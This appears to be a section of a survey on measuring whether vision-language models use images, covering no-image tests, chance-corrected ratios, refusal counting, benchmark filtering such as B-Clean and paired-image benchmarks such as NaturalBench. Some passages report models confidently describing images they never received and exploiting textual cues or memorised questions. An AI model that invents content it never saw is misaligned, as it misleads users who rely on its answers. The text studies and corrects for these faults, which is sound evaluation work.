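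A prompt can also discourage guessing. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 522 tasks about what a photograph or video implies, such as whether a car would fit between two others. GPT-6 Astra scored 53.6% normally and 6.6% without the pictures and videos. Part of the fall may come from the prompt in the second run, which told the model not to guess if it lacked information. The researchers ran each task three times, which helps to separate luck from knowledge. Without the pictures and videos, GPT-6 Astra passed 67 tasks at least once but only 4 on all three attempts, and the passes were mostly on questions with two possible answers.

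### How to count refusals

Testers normally count a refusal as a wrong answer, which makes a model that declines to guess appear more dependent on images than one that guesses freely. *Science Edge Evaluation* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes some of the newest examples. It tested 28 models on 1,116 questions about spectra, gels, microscope images and other laboratory data, with and without the images. The table also shows how often each model withheld an answer and said that the image was missing. The last column, calculated from the others, excludes those replies.

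| Model | Accuracy with images (%) | Accuracy without images (%) | Declined because the image was missing (%) | Accuracy without images, leaving out declined questions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 54.9 | 31.4 | 0.8 | 31.7 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.7 | 19.9 | 48.0 | 38.3 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 53.2 | 19.2 | 48.5 | 37.3 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 44.2 | 24.5 | 8.8 | 26.9 |
| Grok 4.7 | 37.0 | 12.8 | 51.2 | 26.2 |
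| Intern-S1 Pro | 16.3 | 15.6 | 0.5 | 15.7 |

GPT-6 Astra declined almost half the questions, which makes it look much more dependent on images than Gemini 4 Argon when only accuracy is compared. On the questions it did answer, it guessed better than Gemini. The last column probably overstates how well it guesses, since a model that declines sensibly would decline the questions that most need a picture. If it had guessed on every question, its accuracy would probably have been between 19.9% and 38.3%, which is too wide a range to compare the two models.

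How often a model declines depends a good deal on its developer and release date. GPT-5.5 declined 13% of the questions, GPT-5.6 Sol 15% and GPT-6 Astra 48%. Claude Opus 5 never declined because of a missing image.

Removing the images lowered every model's accuracy, and the average fell from 35.5% to 21.0%. The remaining 21% is notable because the benchmark's makers had already removed or revised questions that the text alone could answer. (For ten of the models, the wording or format of some questions differed between the two runs, so the average difference is approximate.)

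Refusals can also distort the score with images. Claude Opus 5.5 refused 500 of the 1,116 questions when it had the images, and Han and colleagues counted each refusal as an error. Its gain from the images therefore appeared small, from 20.9% without them to 30.6% with them. Of the questions it didn't refuse, it answered 56% correctly.

Answers in the wrong format cause the same problem. *Beyond Correct Answers* (2026) asked GPT-4o questions with two possible answers, A and B. Without an image or hints, none of its replies had the required format, so it scored zero and the image appeared to add 65.6 points. Random guessing would have scored 50%, and compared with that baseline, the image added about 16 points.

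### Subtracting what guessing earns

Asadi and colleagues ran four models without images on six benchmarks. The models were GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. Besides the three multiple-choice benchmarks already mentioned, they used VQA-RAD, which has yes/no questions about medical scans, and two video benchmarks, Video-MME and Video-MMMU. They kept the normal prompts, which for most of the benchmarks ordered the model to choose exactly one answer. Their *mirage score* compares the two accuracies:

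mirage score = accuracy without images / accuracy with images × 100%.

The models' average scores were between 70% and 80%. The averages for individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, with the medical ones highest.

This ratio includes correct answers that a model could get by guessing. Suppose a model scores 80% with images and 40% without them on questions with four options. Its mirage score is 40/80, or 50%. Random guessing would score 25%, so the model is 55 points above chance with the images and 15 points above without them. When the images are removed, it keeps 15/55, or 27%, of its advantage over guessing.

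Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Reward, Different Skills*, call the corrected ratio *chance-corrected blind retention*:

ρ = (accuracy without images − c) / (accuracy with images − c),

where c is the chance level. The correction matters most when there are few options. On the yes/no questions of VQA-RAD, a model that read every scan perfectly and flipped a coin without them would have a mirage score of 50%. If it read the scans well enough to score 70%, its mirage score would be 71%, although it still knew nothing without them. This probably accounts for some of the high medical figures.

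Asadi and colleagues also report how many questions three of the models answered correctly without images, as part of B-Clean, their filter for guessable questions. We can use those counts to correct some of the ratios for chance. The table assumes chance levels of 25% for MMMU-Pro, which has four options per question, and 20% for MedXpertQA-MM, which has five.

| Benchmark and model | With images (%) | Without images (%) | Mirage score (%) | Corrected for chance (%) |
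|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro, GPT-5.1 | 76.0 | 47.9 | 63 | 45 |
| MMMU-Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.0 | 49.6 | 73 | 57 |
| MMMU-Pro, Gemini 3 Pro | 81.0 | 44.6 | 55 | 35 |
| MedXpertQA-MM, GPT-5.1 | 65.5 | 43.9 | 67 | 52 |
| MedXpertQA-MM, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.9 | 49.2 | 75 | 64 |
| MedXpertQA-MM, Gemini 3 Pro | 77.8 | 37.9 | 49 | 31 |

The corrected figures are lower but still far from zero. These models could answer many of the questions from the text alone, and on MedXpertQA-MM two of them kept more than half their advantage over guessing.

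The counts also conflict with the paper's claim that accuracy without images was always larger than the gain from adding them. Gemini 3 Pro scored 37.9% without images on MedXpertQA-MM and gained 39.9 points with them. On MicroVQA it scored about 32% and gained about 37 points. Of the three models, it was the most accurate with images and the least accurate without them, although the counts aren't enough to tell whether it guessed badly or declined to answer more often.

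Correcting for chance can also change how benchmarks rank. Ye and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-VL-3B on BLINK, a set of perception tasks, and on the multiple-choice part of MathVerse, a set of maths problems with diagrams. The uncorrected ratios were almost identical, at 83% and 85%. But chance accuracy is 38% on BLINK, where many questions have only two or three options, and 26% on MathVerse. After correction, the model kept 27% of its advantage over chance on BLINK without the image, and 66% on MathVerse. The corrected ratios are less precise because the correction divides by a smaller number. The 95% interval for BLINK runs from 9% to 45%.

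The tester must also choose the chance score, c. HallusionBench asks yes/no questions, and the same model scored 59.8% with images and 47.5% without. If c is 0, as for questions with free-form answers, the model retained 79% of its score without images. If c is 50%, the figure is −26%, because the model scored slightly below chance without images. Setting c to 50% makes more sense for yes/no questions, and it reverses the conclusion.

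For yes/no questions, 50% is the right chance level only if "yes" and "no" are equally common. Lan and colleagues found that several models answered "no" to every question when given no image, which scores 50% on a balanced set. For unbalanced sets, such as questions starting with "Do you see a", the better chance level is the score from always giving the most common answer.

Pooling several models raises the chance level further. Ahmed and colleagues report that, for 46% of their questions, at least one of five commercial models answered correctly without the image. On four-option questions, at least one of five random guessers would be right 76% of the time, so a pooled figure means little without a chance baseline pooled the same way.

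Results vary widely across other 2026 benchmarks. *CueClash* (2026) tests whether models can pick which of two answers correctly describes a spatial relation in a picture. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 85.7% with the picture and 50.3% with the text alone. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 50.3% and 46.5% with the text alone, so all three were close to the 50% expected from guessing. On Singla and colleagues' benchmark, removing the image lowered models' scores on the basic questions by 34 to 61 points. By contrast, *Can Vision-Language Models Truly Understand Images?* (2026) replaced its pictures with noise, and models still averaged about 95% on the items whose original pictures showed ordinary scenes.

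### Three measures of reliance

A picture may also matter only for facts that a sentence or two could convey. Harvey Fu and colleagues tested for this in *Seeing Is Not Reasoning* (May 2026) by adding a run with a written caption in place of the image. They tested eight open VLMs with 1 to 30 billion parameters on nine benchmarks. InternVL3-14B, one of the eight, wrote all the captions.

Their first measure is *Visual Dependence*, the share of a model's accuracy that disappears with the image:

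Visual Dependence = (accuracy with image − accuracy without image) / accuracy with image.

This is simply 100% minus the mirage score, so it has the same problem with chance. *Caption Substitution* compares the image with the caption instead:

Caption Substitution = (accuracy with image − accuracy with caption) / accuracy with image.

Despite its name, the measure is high when a caption is a poor substitute for the image. It is zero when the caption works as well as the image and negative when the caption works better.

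*Modality Differential* starts from a baseline, the average accuracy with no image, a white image and a noise image. Let g_image be the gain over that baseline from the real image, and g_caption the gain from the caption. Then

Modality Differential = (g_image − g_caption) / (|g_image| + |g_caption|).

The researchers calculate this for each question and average the results. If the baseline is 40%, the caption gives 60% and the image gives 80%, the caption adds 20 points and the image adds 40, so the measure is 0.33. It ranges from −1, when only the caption helps, to +1, when only the image helps. A value near zero is ambiguous, because the image and the caption may help equally or hardly at all.

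The table gives the first measure for each benchmark, averaged over the eight models.

| Benchmark | Accuracy with image (%) | Accuracy without image (%) | Visual Dependence (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RefCOCO | 73.5 | 1.6 | 97.8 |
| WorldVQA | 7.2 | 0.8 | 88.8 |
| CountBench | 78.6 | 9.5 | 87.9 |
| InfoVQA | 66.0 | 16.9 | 74.4 |
| SPARKLE-Basic | 56.5 | 20.9 | 63.0 |
| CLEVR | 88.8 | 38.2 | 57.0 |
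| SPARKLE-TSP | 7.2 | 4.8 | 34.5 |
| MMMU | 46.5 | 42.7 | 8.3 |
| RealWorldQA | 5.5 | 6.1 | −10.7 |

RefCOCO and MMMU differ sharply in how much they depend on the image. In this version of RefCOCO, the model has to describe whatever lies inside a red box, which is nearly impossible to guess. On MMMU, the university-level benchmark from which MMMU-Pro derives, removing the images lowered the score by only 3.8 points. Part of the difference comes from the format, since picking one of MMMU's options at random is often enough to get the right answer, while a random description is almost never correct.

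Fu and colleagues warn that the measure is unreliable when accuracy is below 10% even with the image. RealWorldQA's −10.7% comes from a difference of 0.6 points, and WorldVQA's 88.8% from a difference of 6.4 points. The sample question for RealWorldQA is to pick the smallest of three objects. A random guess would be right a third of the time, so an accuracy of 5.5% may point to a fault in the prompts or the marking.

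Visual Dependence declined slightly as models grew, from 73–74% for models with 1 or 2 billion parameters to 68–70% for those with 30 billion. Fu and colleagues suggest that larger language models can answer more questions from what they already know, which would not mean that they use images less. For example, a small model that scores 10% without images and 50% with them has a Visual Dependence of 80%. A larger model that scores 20% and 60% gains the same 40 points from images, but its Visual Dependence is 67%. The averages also include the three benchmarks with very low accuracy, so a decline of about five points is weak evidence for any conclusion.

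Differences between model families were larger. On MMMU, all three InternVL3.5 models did better without the image than with it, and better still with a caption instead. The 1-billion-parameter version scored 27.3% with the image, about 35% without it and about 40% with a caption. Fu and colleagues read this as a sign that the answers were in the training data and that the image interfered. The smallest model may also have gained from captions because they came from a model 14 times its size that could probably interpret the pictures better, but this doesn't explain why it improved with no image at all. The Qwen3-VL models scored higher on MMMU with the image than with a caption or with neither.

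A model can do as well with a caption as with a picture and still need the information in the picture. On CueClash, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 85.7% with the picture and 86.3% when exact pixel measurements, given as text, replaced it. Caption Substitution would be close to zero here, but the model scored at chance when given only the questions, so it needed the information in the picture and could use it in either form.

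### What the scores leave open

A model that guesses well without images may still use them when it has them. If it scores 40% without images and 80% with them, the images are necessary for at least half of its correct answers. It might also have used them for the other half, even though it could have guessed those answers. The Decoder's *AI models confidently describe images they never saw* interprets a mirage score of 70% to 80% as meaning that the image contributed only the remaining 20% to 30%, but that remainder is the least the images could have contributed.

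Ahmed and colleagues offer a reason why good guessing and good vision can go together. Ordinary training data contain no questions with missing images, so nothing in training determines what a model should do with one. Suppose that it fills the gap by averaging over the images that usually accompany such a question:

p(answer | question, no image) = Σ p(answer | question, image) × p̂(image | question),

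where the sum runs over possible images and p̂ is how likely the training data make each one. A model asked about the colour of an absent banana would then answer "yellow", but the same model could answer "green" every time it received a green one. The averaging is an assumption, but it would also explain the invented diseases, since medical images often enter datasets because they show something wrong.

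On this account, a high score without images is mainly a fact about the questions. Ahmed and colleagues prove that the best model that ignores images has a higher training loss than the best model that uses them, by exactly

I(answer; image | question) = H(answer | question) − H(answer | question, image).

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, so the difference is how much the image reduces uncertainty about the answer once the question is known. The smaller the difference, the less a no-image test can distinguish a model that uses the image from one that doesn't. As a rough practical check, the researchers measured how much images improved the accuracy of five commercial models in ten domains, and found gains of 1 to 77 points.

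A refusal does not show that a model uses its images either. A model can detect that an image is missing, and decline to answer, without using the content of the images it does receive. Because grounded and ungrounded replies can look the same, *Mirage Probes* (2026) compares replies with and without the image and treats the result only as a proxy.

A fall in accuracy without images also doesn't prove that a model's latest training improved its vision. Ye and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B on geometry problems by reinforcement learning, rewarding correct answers. When they replaced all the training images with grey squares, the model still improved by 12.5 points on a test with real images, about half the 23.8 points it gained when trained on real images. When the test also used grey squares, the same model improved by only 1.4 points. Most of its gain therefore appeared only with real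 images, even though this round of training had included none.

Asadi and colleagues trained a text-only model on chest X-ray questions, and it beat all the multimodal models they compared it with. They still do not claim that models never use images or that every high benchmark score is invalid, and they say that they did not identify the internal mechanism behind mirages.

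## Finding and removing questions that the text gives away

A no-image test gives one score for a whole benchmark. To repair the benchmark, its makers also need to know which questions a model can answer from the text alone and what in the text makes that possible.

### Where the cues are

Unbalanced answers are the easiest cue to find, because you only have to count how often each answer is correct. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (Brown, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports such counts for two tests of spatial understanding. In VSI-Bench, which uses videos of rooms, "2" is the answer to more than half of the counting questions. Among the CV-Bench questions about which object is closer, books are the correct answer in 60 of the 64 that include them, and a bookcase is correct in none of 42.

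The wording can also suggest or even state the answer. Burgess, Nirschl and colleagues (2025) illustrate this in *MicroVQA* with a picture of a green field. "What color is the grass?" suggests the answer, and "What color is the green grass?" states it. If one of the wrong options is "pink", a model can rule it out without the picture.

In a draft benchmark of questions about microscope images, the wrong options were so weak that GPT-4o could answer most questions without the images. Twelve biologists wrote the questions and long answers to them, spending 30 to 40 minutes on each question. The researchers then used an ordinary prompt to have a language model turn these into multiple-choice questions. GPT-4o scored 85.1% with the images and 82.7% without them. When the researchers also withheld the options on a subset of the questions, it rarely gave a good answer, so most of the help must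 have come from the options. One cue was length, as the correct options were about twice as long as the wrong ones.

A model may also have seen the test questions in training, since most benchmarks are public and developers collect training data from the web. Asadi and colleagues found that, without images, Gemini 3 Pro scored higher when the prompt named the benchmark, which suggests that it had learned something specific to that benchmark. One way to look for memorised questions is to reword them and see whether the score falls. But in *CleanScore*, Opoku and Banahene (2026) deliberately planted a memorisation effect, and rewording missed a substantial share of it, so a stable score doesn't prove that a model has never seen the questions.

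Reading the questions is not enough to find every cue. *Mirage Probes* used GPT-5-mini to classify questions by whether they needed their images. It consistently labeled as image-dependent the VQA-RAD questions that models had answered as though they had been given a scan.

### Training a text-only model on the questions

A no-image test with an ordinary model can also miss cues that a model would learn from training on such questions. *Reducing Text Bias in Synthetically Generated MCQAs for VLMs in Autonomous Driving* (Kulgod, Ye and colleagues, 2026) shows that the difference can be large. Its questions asked what manoeuvre a particular road user was making in a ten-second overhead clip of traffic. Gemini 2.5 phrased the correct answer and then wrote the wrong options. The researchers checked a sample for obvious giveaways and confirmed that the correct answers were evenly spread over the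 four positions.

Without the video, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 38.1% and Qwen2-VL-7B scored 29.6%, against a chance level of 25%. The researchers then trained a smaller model, Qwen2-VL-2B, on questions of this kind with their videos. When they blanked the video at test time, it still scored 91.9%, excluding questions with the option "agent not visible", which would be a sensible answer to a blank video. The options gave away nearly every correct answer, but only to a model trained on questions like these.

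ReXVQA, a benchmark of about 696,000 multiple-choice questions on chest X-rays, has a similar weakness. GPT-4o wrote the questions from radiologists' reports without seeing the X-rays (Pal, Lee and colleagues, 2025). Radiologists reviewed samples for accuracy and clarity, but such a review can miss medically sound questions that give away their answers.

Asadi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a text-only language model with 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 of ReXVQA's public training questions with the images removed. On held-out test questions, it beat every frontier multimodal model they compared it with, and it beat the radiologists' average by more than 10%. The base model came out about nine months before ReXVQA, so it is unlikely to have seen the test questions during pretraining.

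The comparison with radiologists is weaker than it sounds. Pal and colleagues' human readers were three radiology residents, doctors still in training, who answered 200 sampled cases. The best scored 77.3%. None of them had practised on 100,000 questions from the same source. The result shows that a high score on ReXVQA isn't evidence that a model can read X-rays, but it leaves open whether the multimodal models used the same cues.

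Most benchmarks come without training questions. Brown and colleagues therefore train on the test set itself, using cross-validation so that the model never answers a question it has trained on. They split the questions at random into five groups, train a text-only model on four of them with the correct answers, and test it on the fifth. They repeat this until every group has been the test group once. For a multiple-choice question x, the bias score s(x) is the probability that the trained model gives to the correct option. If s₀(x) is the same model's score before this training, then

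Δs(x) = s(x) − s₀(x)

measures how much the other questions in the benchmark helped it to answer. A high s₀(x) points to general knowledge, and a high Δs(x) to patterns in the benchmark. For example, a model might know how tall refrigerators usually are before it sees any of the questions, but it has to learn that "2" is the usual count.

The table gives the averages for a text-only model with 7 billion parameters, Qwen2-7B. Questions with numerical answers receive partial credit for closeness.

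| Benchmark | Before training | After training on the other questions | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench | 24.7 | 42.7 | 17.9 |
| CV-Bench | 47.3 | 60.3 | 13.1 |
| MMStar | 24.2 | 29.5 | 5.4 |
| VideoMME | 29.2 | 33.4 | 4.1 |
| MMMU | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 |

VSI-Bench and CV-Bench use question templates and have the largest gains. MMMU has none, yet GPT-4o answered 52.3% of its multiple-choice questions correctly without images. Most of that success probably comes from GPT-4o's prior knowledge, which this kind of audit cannot remove.

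The gains vary somewhat between runs and with the scoring method. Repeat runs on CV-Bench gave gains of 13 to 18 points, and the gain on MMMU was 5.4 points when the researchers counted correct answers instead of averaging probabilities. A small gain is only a lower limit, because a stronger model might achieve a larger one. Questions about the same room can help answer one another, but keeping each room's questions in one group lowered the VSI-Bench gain only to 17.0 points.

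When a model learns these patterns in ordinary training, its higher score can look like better vision. Brown and colleagues trained a video model, LLaVA-Video-7B, on 10,000 questions about other rooms, made with VSI-Bench's templates. Its VSI-Bench score rose by 20.4 points with the videos and by 18.8 points without them.

### Changing the options or dropping the questions

Kulgod and colleagues had used a model to write the wrong options for their driving questions. They replaced these with answers that described a different manoeuvre, taken from the correct answers to other questions. Every option was then true of some clip, so style no longer marked the wrong ones. A model trained on the new questions scored 27.9% with the video blanked, 2.9 points above chance.

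The model trained on the new questions also responded more sensibly to a blank video. When "agent not visible" was one of the wrong options, it picked the correct manoeuvre 0.2% of the time, presumably because it almost always chose "agent not visible". The model trained on the original questions still picked the correct manoeuvre 64.7% of the time. With the video present, accuracy fell from 93.8% to 75.7%, but it recovered to 88.1% when the researchers also trained the image encoder. They tested one small model on one task, and the method needs a supply of correct answers that can serve as wrong options in other questions.

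Burgess and colleagues could not reuse answers in this way because theirs were long and specialised. They first improved the prompt used to generate the options, which made the correct and wrong options almost equal in length. They then ran a loop of language models. One model answered the question without the image and explained its strategy, another rewrote the question and options to defeat that strategy, and a third checked that the meaning had not changed. A question passed when GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had each answered it wrongly in two runs, and the biologist who wrote it then reviewed the result.

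The loop made the questions much harder without making them depend much on the images. It lowered the accuracy of OpenAI's o1 with the images from 81.6% to 52.8%, but o1 still scored 49.2% without them. Six other models scored between 1.9 and 5.8 points lower without the images than with them. Random guessing would have scored 22.0%. The loop also lowered the accuracy of the two models used in it more than that of most of the others, so the finished test is slightly biased against those two.

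The remaining option is to delete questions. Brown and colleagues wrote filters for each type of question in VSI-Bench and removed 54% of the questions. The score of a LLaVA-Video model they had trained on similar questions then fell from 44.7% to 32.0% without the videos, and from 57.1% to 48.7% with them. The gap between the two scores, which measures how much the videos help, therefore grew from 12.4 points to 16.7. Deleting the same number of questions at random left the gap at 12.4 points on average, so the improvement came from the choice of questions. An automatic method that repeatedly removed the questions with the highest bias scores, one question type at a time, increased the gap to between 14.1 and 14.7 points.

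The same approach had little effect on MMMU, where cross-validation had found few patterns to remove. A model's gain from images was 6.7 points before the 100 questions with the highest Δs(x) were removed and 7.5 points after, a change well within the range that random deletion produced.

### Filters built with earlier models

Benchmark makers have also used the no-image test to choose questions. According to Brown and colleagues, the makers of MMStar (2024) excluded questions that language models answered correctly without the image, then reviewed the rest by hand. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) describes the resulting benchmark as 1,500 four-option questions in six equal categories. The text of these questions gave away fairly little to Qwen2-7B, a small text-only model from 2024, which scored 24.2, about the chance level, before training on them and 29.5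 afterwards. These scores are weak evidence of what a current frontier model could guess.

MMMU-Pro began in a similar way, by removing the MMMU questions that text-only models could answer, but its filtering has been less effective. Asadi and colleagues' three models scored 45% to 50% without images on a four-option version. *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026) reports scores of 62.9% with images and 41.9% without for GLM-5.3, a large language model to which researchers had attached an image encoder by training only the connector.

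Filtering removes only the questions that the models used for it can guess from the text, and later models know more. Brown and colleagues found that moving to a larger language model raised MMMU scores by more than adding the images did. The questions left after filtering are also public, so developers may have trained later models on them.

### B-Clean

Asadi and colleagues designed B-Clean to avoid this ageing by filtering again for each comparison, with the very models under test. It has four steps:

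1. Run every model on the full benchmark without images, and record the questions that each answers correctly.
2. Remove every question that at least one model answered correctly.
3. If desired, train a text-only model on the removed questions and any public training set, and also remove the questions that it answers correctly.
4. Run all the models with images on the questions that remain.

They applied it to three benchmarks, skipping the optional third step. The table gives the number of questions and each model's accuracy with images, before and after filtering.

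| | MicroVQA | MedXpertQA-MM | MMMU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 1,042 → 240 | 2,000 → 514 | 1,730 → 428 |
| GPT-5.1 (%) | 61.5 → 15.4 | 65.5 → 41.1 | 76.0 → 67.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (%) | 63.5 → 22.1 | 65.9 → 39.1 | 68.0 → 68.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (%) | 68.8 → 23.2 | 77.8 → 52.3 | 81.0 → 72.8 |

All three models had missed every remaining MMMU-Pro question without images, but they answered about 70% of them correctly when given the images. This is good evidence that the models use the images in MMMU-Pro, even though much of the benchmark can be guessed without them.

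Asadi and colleagues also stress that the ranking changed on two of the benchmarks, where GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro swapped places and Gemini 3 Pro stayed first. After filtering, the two models that swapped differed by about 5 questions on MMMU-Pro and 10 on MedXpertQA-MM, too few to establish a new order. GPT-5.1's loss of its 8-point lead over Gemini 2.5 Pro on MMMU-Pro is more notable.

The removal of about three quarters of each benchmark looks like a measure of how many questions the text gives away. Some simple arithmetic, which is not in Asadi and colleagues' paper, shows that it isn't. Pooling several models raises the chance level. If three models guess at random on questions with five options, the probability that at least one of them is right is

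1 − 0.8³ = 0.49.

B-Clean would therefore remove 49% of a benchmark even if its text gave away nothing. The next table compares the share of questions that would be removed by chance with the share actually removed. For MicroVQA it uses the 22.0% chance level that Burgess and colleagues report, because some questions have fewer than five options. The middle column uses each model's actual accuracy without images, but assumes that one model's success on a question doesn't make another's more likely.

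| Benchmark | Removed if all three guessed at random (%) | Removed if their successes were independent (%) | Actually removed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA | 52 | 79 | 77 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | 49 | 82 | 74 |
| MMMU-Pro | 58 | 85 | 75 |

The models guessed better than chance, so some of the removed questions did contain cues. But on MicroVQA, the three models' correct answers had almost no extra overlap. If the cues had given all three models the answers to the same questions, that overlap would have been large, and B-Clean would have removed far fewer questions than predicted in the middle column. One explanation is that MicroVQA's text seldom reveals the answer outright but often lets models rule out an option or two, and each model then guesses among the rest.

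The scores after filtering are also hard to interpret. GPT-5.1's 15.4% on MicroVQA is about 37 correct answers out of 240. Random guessing would give about 50, and would score as low as 37 only a few per cent of the time. The low score is probably a result of how B-Clean selects questions. It keeps only questions that GPT-5.1 got wrong without the image, so GPT-5.1 is wrong again whenever it gives the same answer with the image. A model that ignored all images would score zero if it always repeated its answers, and about 20% if it guessed afresh each time.

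A similar pattern appears in *ASTERISM* (2026), a benchmark of questions about sets of images. It excludes questions that a model could answer from a single image. When 31 open models chose a wrong option on the remaining questions, they often repeated an answer they had given from one image alone.

GPT-5.1's score fell from 61.5% to 15.4%, but it did not necessarily earn the other 46 points without using images. The same figures imply that, with the images, it answered about 75% of the removed questions correctly, including some it had missed without them. The low score does suggest that the images seldom changed a wrong answer into a right one on the remaining MicroVQA questions. Those questions may also be unusually difficult or have mistakes in their answer keys, in which case a correct answer would be marked wrong with or without the image.

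Asadi and colleagues say that B-Clean scores should only be used to compare the models that took part in the filtering. A new model would have an unfair advantage because the filtering would not have removed its own lucky guesses.

Yuan, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *MMGist*, used a filter that is less affected by lucky guesses. They ran five models without images eight times each on 23,250 questions from 18 benchmarks, and removed a question only if the average accuracy was above 50%, or above 80% for yes/no questions. The filter would almost never remove a four-option question if all 40 answers were independent random guesses, but a model tends to repeat its answers. If each model guessed at random once and repeated that guess all eight times, the filter would remove about 10% of these questions by luck, whereas a rule like B-Clean's would remove 76%.

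The filter removed 40.7% of the questions. Yuan and colleagues then removed questions that nearly every model answered correctly with the image, which left 8,831. People checked the suspicious ones and confirmed that 1,569, or 18% of those left, had faults such as wrong answer keys and ambiguous wording. A filtered benchmark can therefore contain many faulty questions, and B-Clean has no step for removing them.

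Filtering lowered the average score across 27 models by 20.3% but hardly changed their ranking. The order on the final 7,262 questions had a correlation of 0.98 with the order on the full set. Guessable and very easy questions seem to have raised all the models' scores.

### Writing questions from the image alone

Benchmark makers can also write new questions from the image instead of removing cues from existing ones. Singla and colleagues took 540 images from 21 public benchmarks and had Gemini 2.5 Pro write four questions about each. It based three of them on the original question or on simpler sub-questions about the image, and wrote the fourth from the image alone. Because the four questions share an image, differences in accuracy between them come from the questions.

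The questions written from the image alone were the hardest for all eleven models. Qwen3.5-9B scored 69.3% on the original questions and 42.0% on these, and Phi-4 Multimodal fell from 49.8% to 10.0%. Without the images, six open models scored 1% to 9% across the four versions.

Those low scores don't show that rewriting removed the cues, because the same six models scored only 5% to 9% on the original questions without images. The scores were probably low mostly because the questions called for free-form answers, which are hard to guess. Singla and colleagues also did not test the proprietary models without images, and those might have guessed better.

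When Gemini wrote questions from the image alone, human reviewers corrected 42.8% of its answers, compared with 12% to 22% for the other three versions. Singla and colleagues take this as a sign that the questions are difficult. It also means that Gemini often could not answer its own questions, and that without the reviewers, the benchmark would have marked many correct answers as wrong.

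## Keeping the question and changing the image

Filtering can remove questions that a model could guess, but it can't show whether the model used the images for the questions that remain. A more direct test is to ask the same question about two images that need different answers. For example, "Is the banana yellow?" can be asked about a photograph of a yellow banana and then about one of a green banana. A model that answers from the wording alone gives the same answer both times, so it can be right about only one of them.

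### Scoring in pairs

Suppose that each question has two possible answers. As before, a model reads the image correctly with probability g and otherwise falls back on the answer it expects. That fixed answer is right for exactly one image in each pair, so the model always gets that image right and gets the other right with probability g. Therefore

accuracy on single items = (1 + g) / 2,

accuracy on pairs = g,

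where a pair counts only if both answers are right.

| Model | Single items right (%) | Pairs right (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Always gives the same answer | 50 | 0 |
| Tosses a coin for each image | 50 | 25 |
| Uses the image half the time, otherwise gives the fixed answer | 75 | 50 |
| Always reads the image correctly | 100 | 100 |

Using the picture half the time gains a model only 6.5 points on the unbalanced "Do you see a" questions, but 50 points on pairs.

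### From clip art to photographs

The first balanced pairs were clip-art scenes. For *Yin and Yang* (2015), workers altered scenes so that the same yes/no question had the opposite answer. *Graph-Structured Representations for Visual Question Answering* (2016) notes that a model that always gives the most common answer is right on about half of these scenes but never on both scenes in a pair.

Photographs are harder to rearrange, so Goyal and colleagues had workers choose a similar one instead. The resulting dataset, VQA v2 (2017), has about 1.1 million image-question pairs. Ten other workers then answered each question for the new photograph. In about 9% of cases, their most common answer was the same as for the original, so those pairs of photographs did not work as intended.

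Scoring the questions in pairs showed how little some models of the time distinguished between the photographs. One network, trained on the original dataset, scored 50.3% on the balanced questions individually, but answered correctly for both photographs in only 13.5% of pairs. It gave the same answer for both photographs in 59.9% of pairs. After training on balanced data, it got 17.7% of pairs right and gave the same answer in 49.4%.

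### NaturalBench

*NaturalBench* (2024) extends the design to two images and two questions, with answers that alternate. If the answer to the first question is "yes" for image A and "no" for image B, the answers to the second are reversed. A model therefore fails if it ignores either the question or the image.

Its makers looked for pairs of photographs whose captions were mixed up by CLIP and BLIP-2, two older models that match images with text. ChatGPT used the two captions to write questions that should have a different answer for each photograph. Two people answered each question from the photograph, with "unanswerable" as a third choice, and the makers kept the question only if both gave the correct answer. The English part has 7,600 combinations of image and question.

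To check whether the text gave away the answers, the researchers trained GPT-3.5 on half of the questions and answers without any images. It did no better than chance on the other half, although the same method had raised its scores well above chance on earlier benchmarks.

The table gives accuracy at four levels of strictness, each as a percentage.

| | Single items | Both images for a question | Both questions for an image | All four |
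|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 50.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 6.3 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 67.3 | 37.7 | 43.8 | 12.7 |
| GPT-4o | 81.6 | 64.4 | 66.4 | 39.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.2 | 67.5 | 68.8 | 47.3 |
| OpenAI o3 | 86.1 | 73.4 | 75.0 | 55.1 |
| People | 97.5 | 94.6 | 95.0 | 92.1 |

The gap between o3 and people is 11 points on single items and 37 points on the all-four score. Some of the increase comes from the scoring, since one mistake fails the whole group of four.

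A low paired score doesn't have to mean that the model ignored the images, because it could also have misread them. We can partly separate the two from the first two columns. When a model fails a pair, it has either given the same answer twice, with one of them right, or got both wrong. The share with both wrong is

pairs right − (2 × single items right − 100%).

For o3 this is 1.2%, so it gave the same answer twice for about 25% of the questions. If its mistakes had been scattered at random, it would have done so for 24%. LLaVA-1.5-7B, a much older model, gave the same answer twice for 59% of the questions, compared with 44% for scattered mistakes. The older model shows a clear tendency to repeat an answer whatever the image, while o3 shows hardly any.

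An image can change the probabilities a model gives to each answer even when the answer itself stays the same. The researchers compared these probabilities for GPT-4o and required a different answer for each image in a pair. GPT-4o then got 94.0% of the pairs right, up from 65.0% with the same method but without this requirement. Chance is 50% with the requirement, because only the order of the two answers is left to decide. So GPT-4o usually gave "yes" a higher probability for the right image, but often not by enough to change its answer. The requirement can't be applied in ordinary use, where a model sees only one image.

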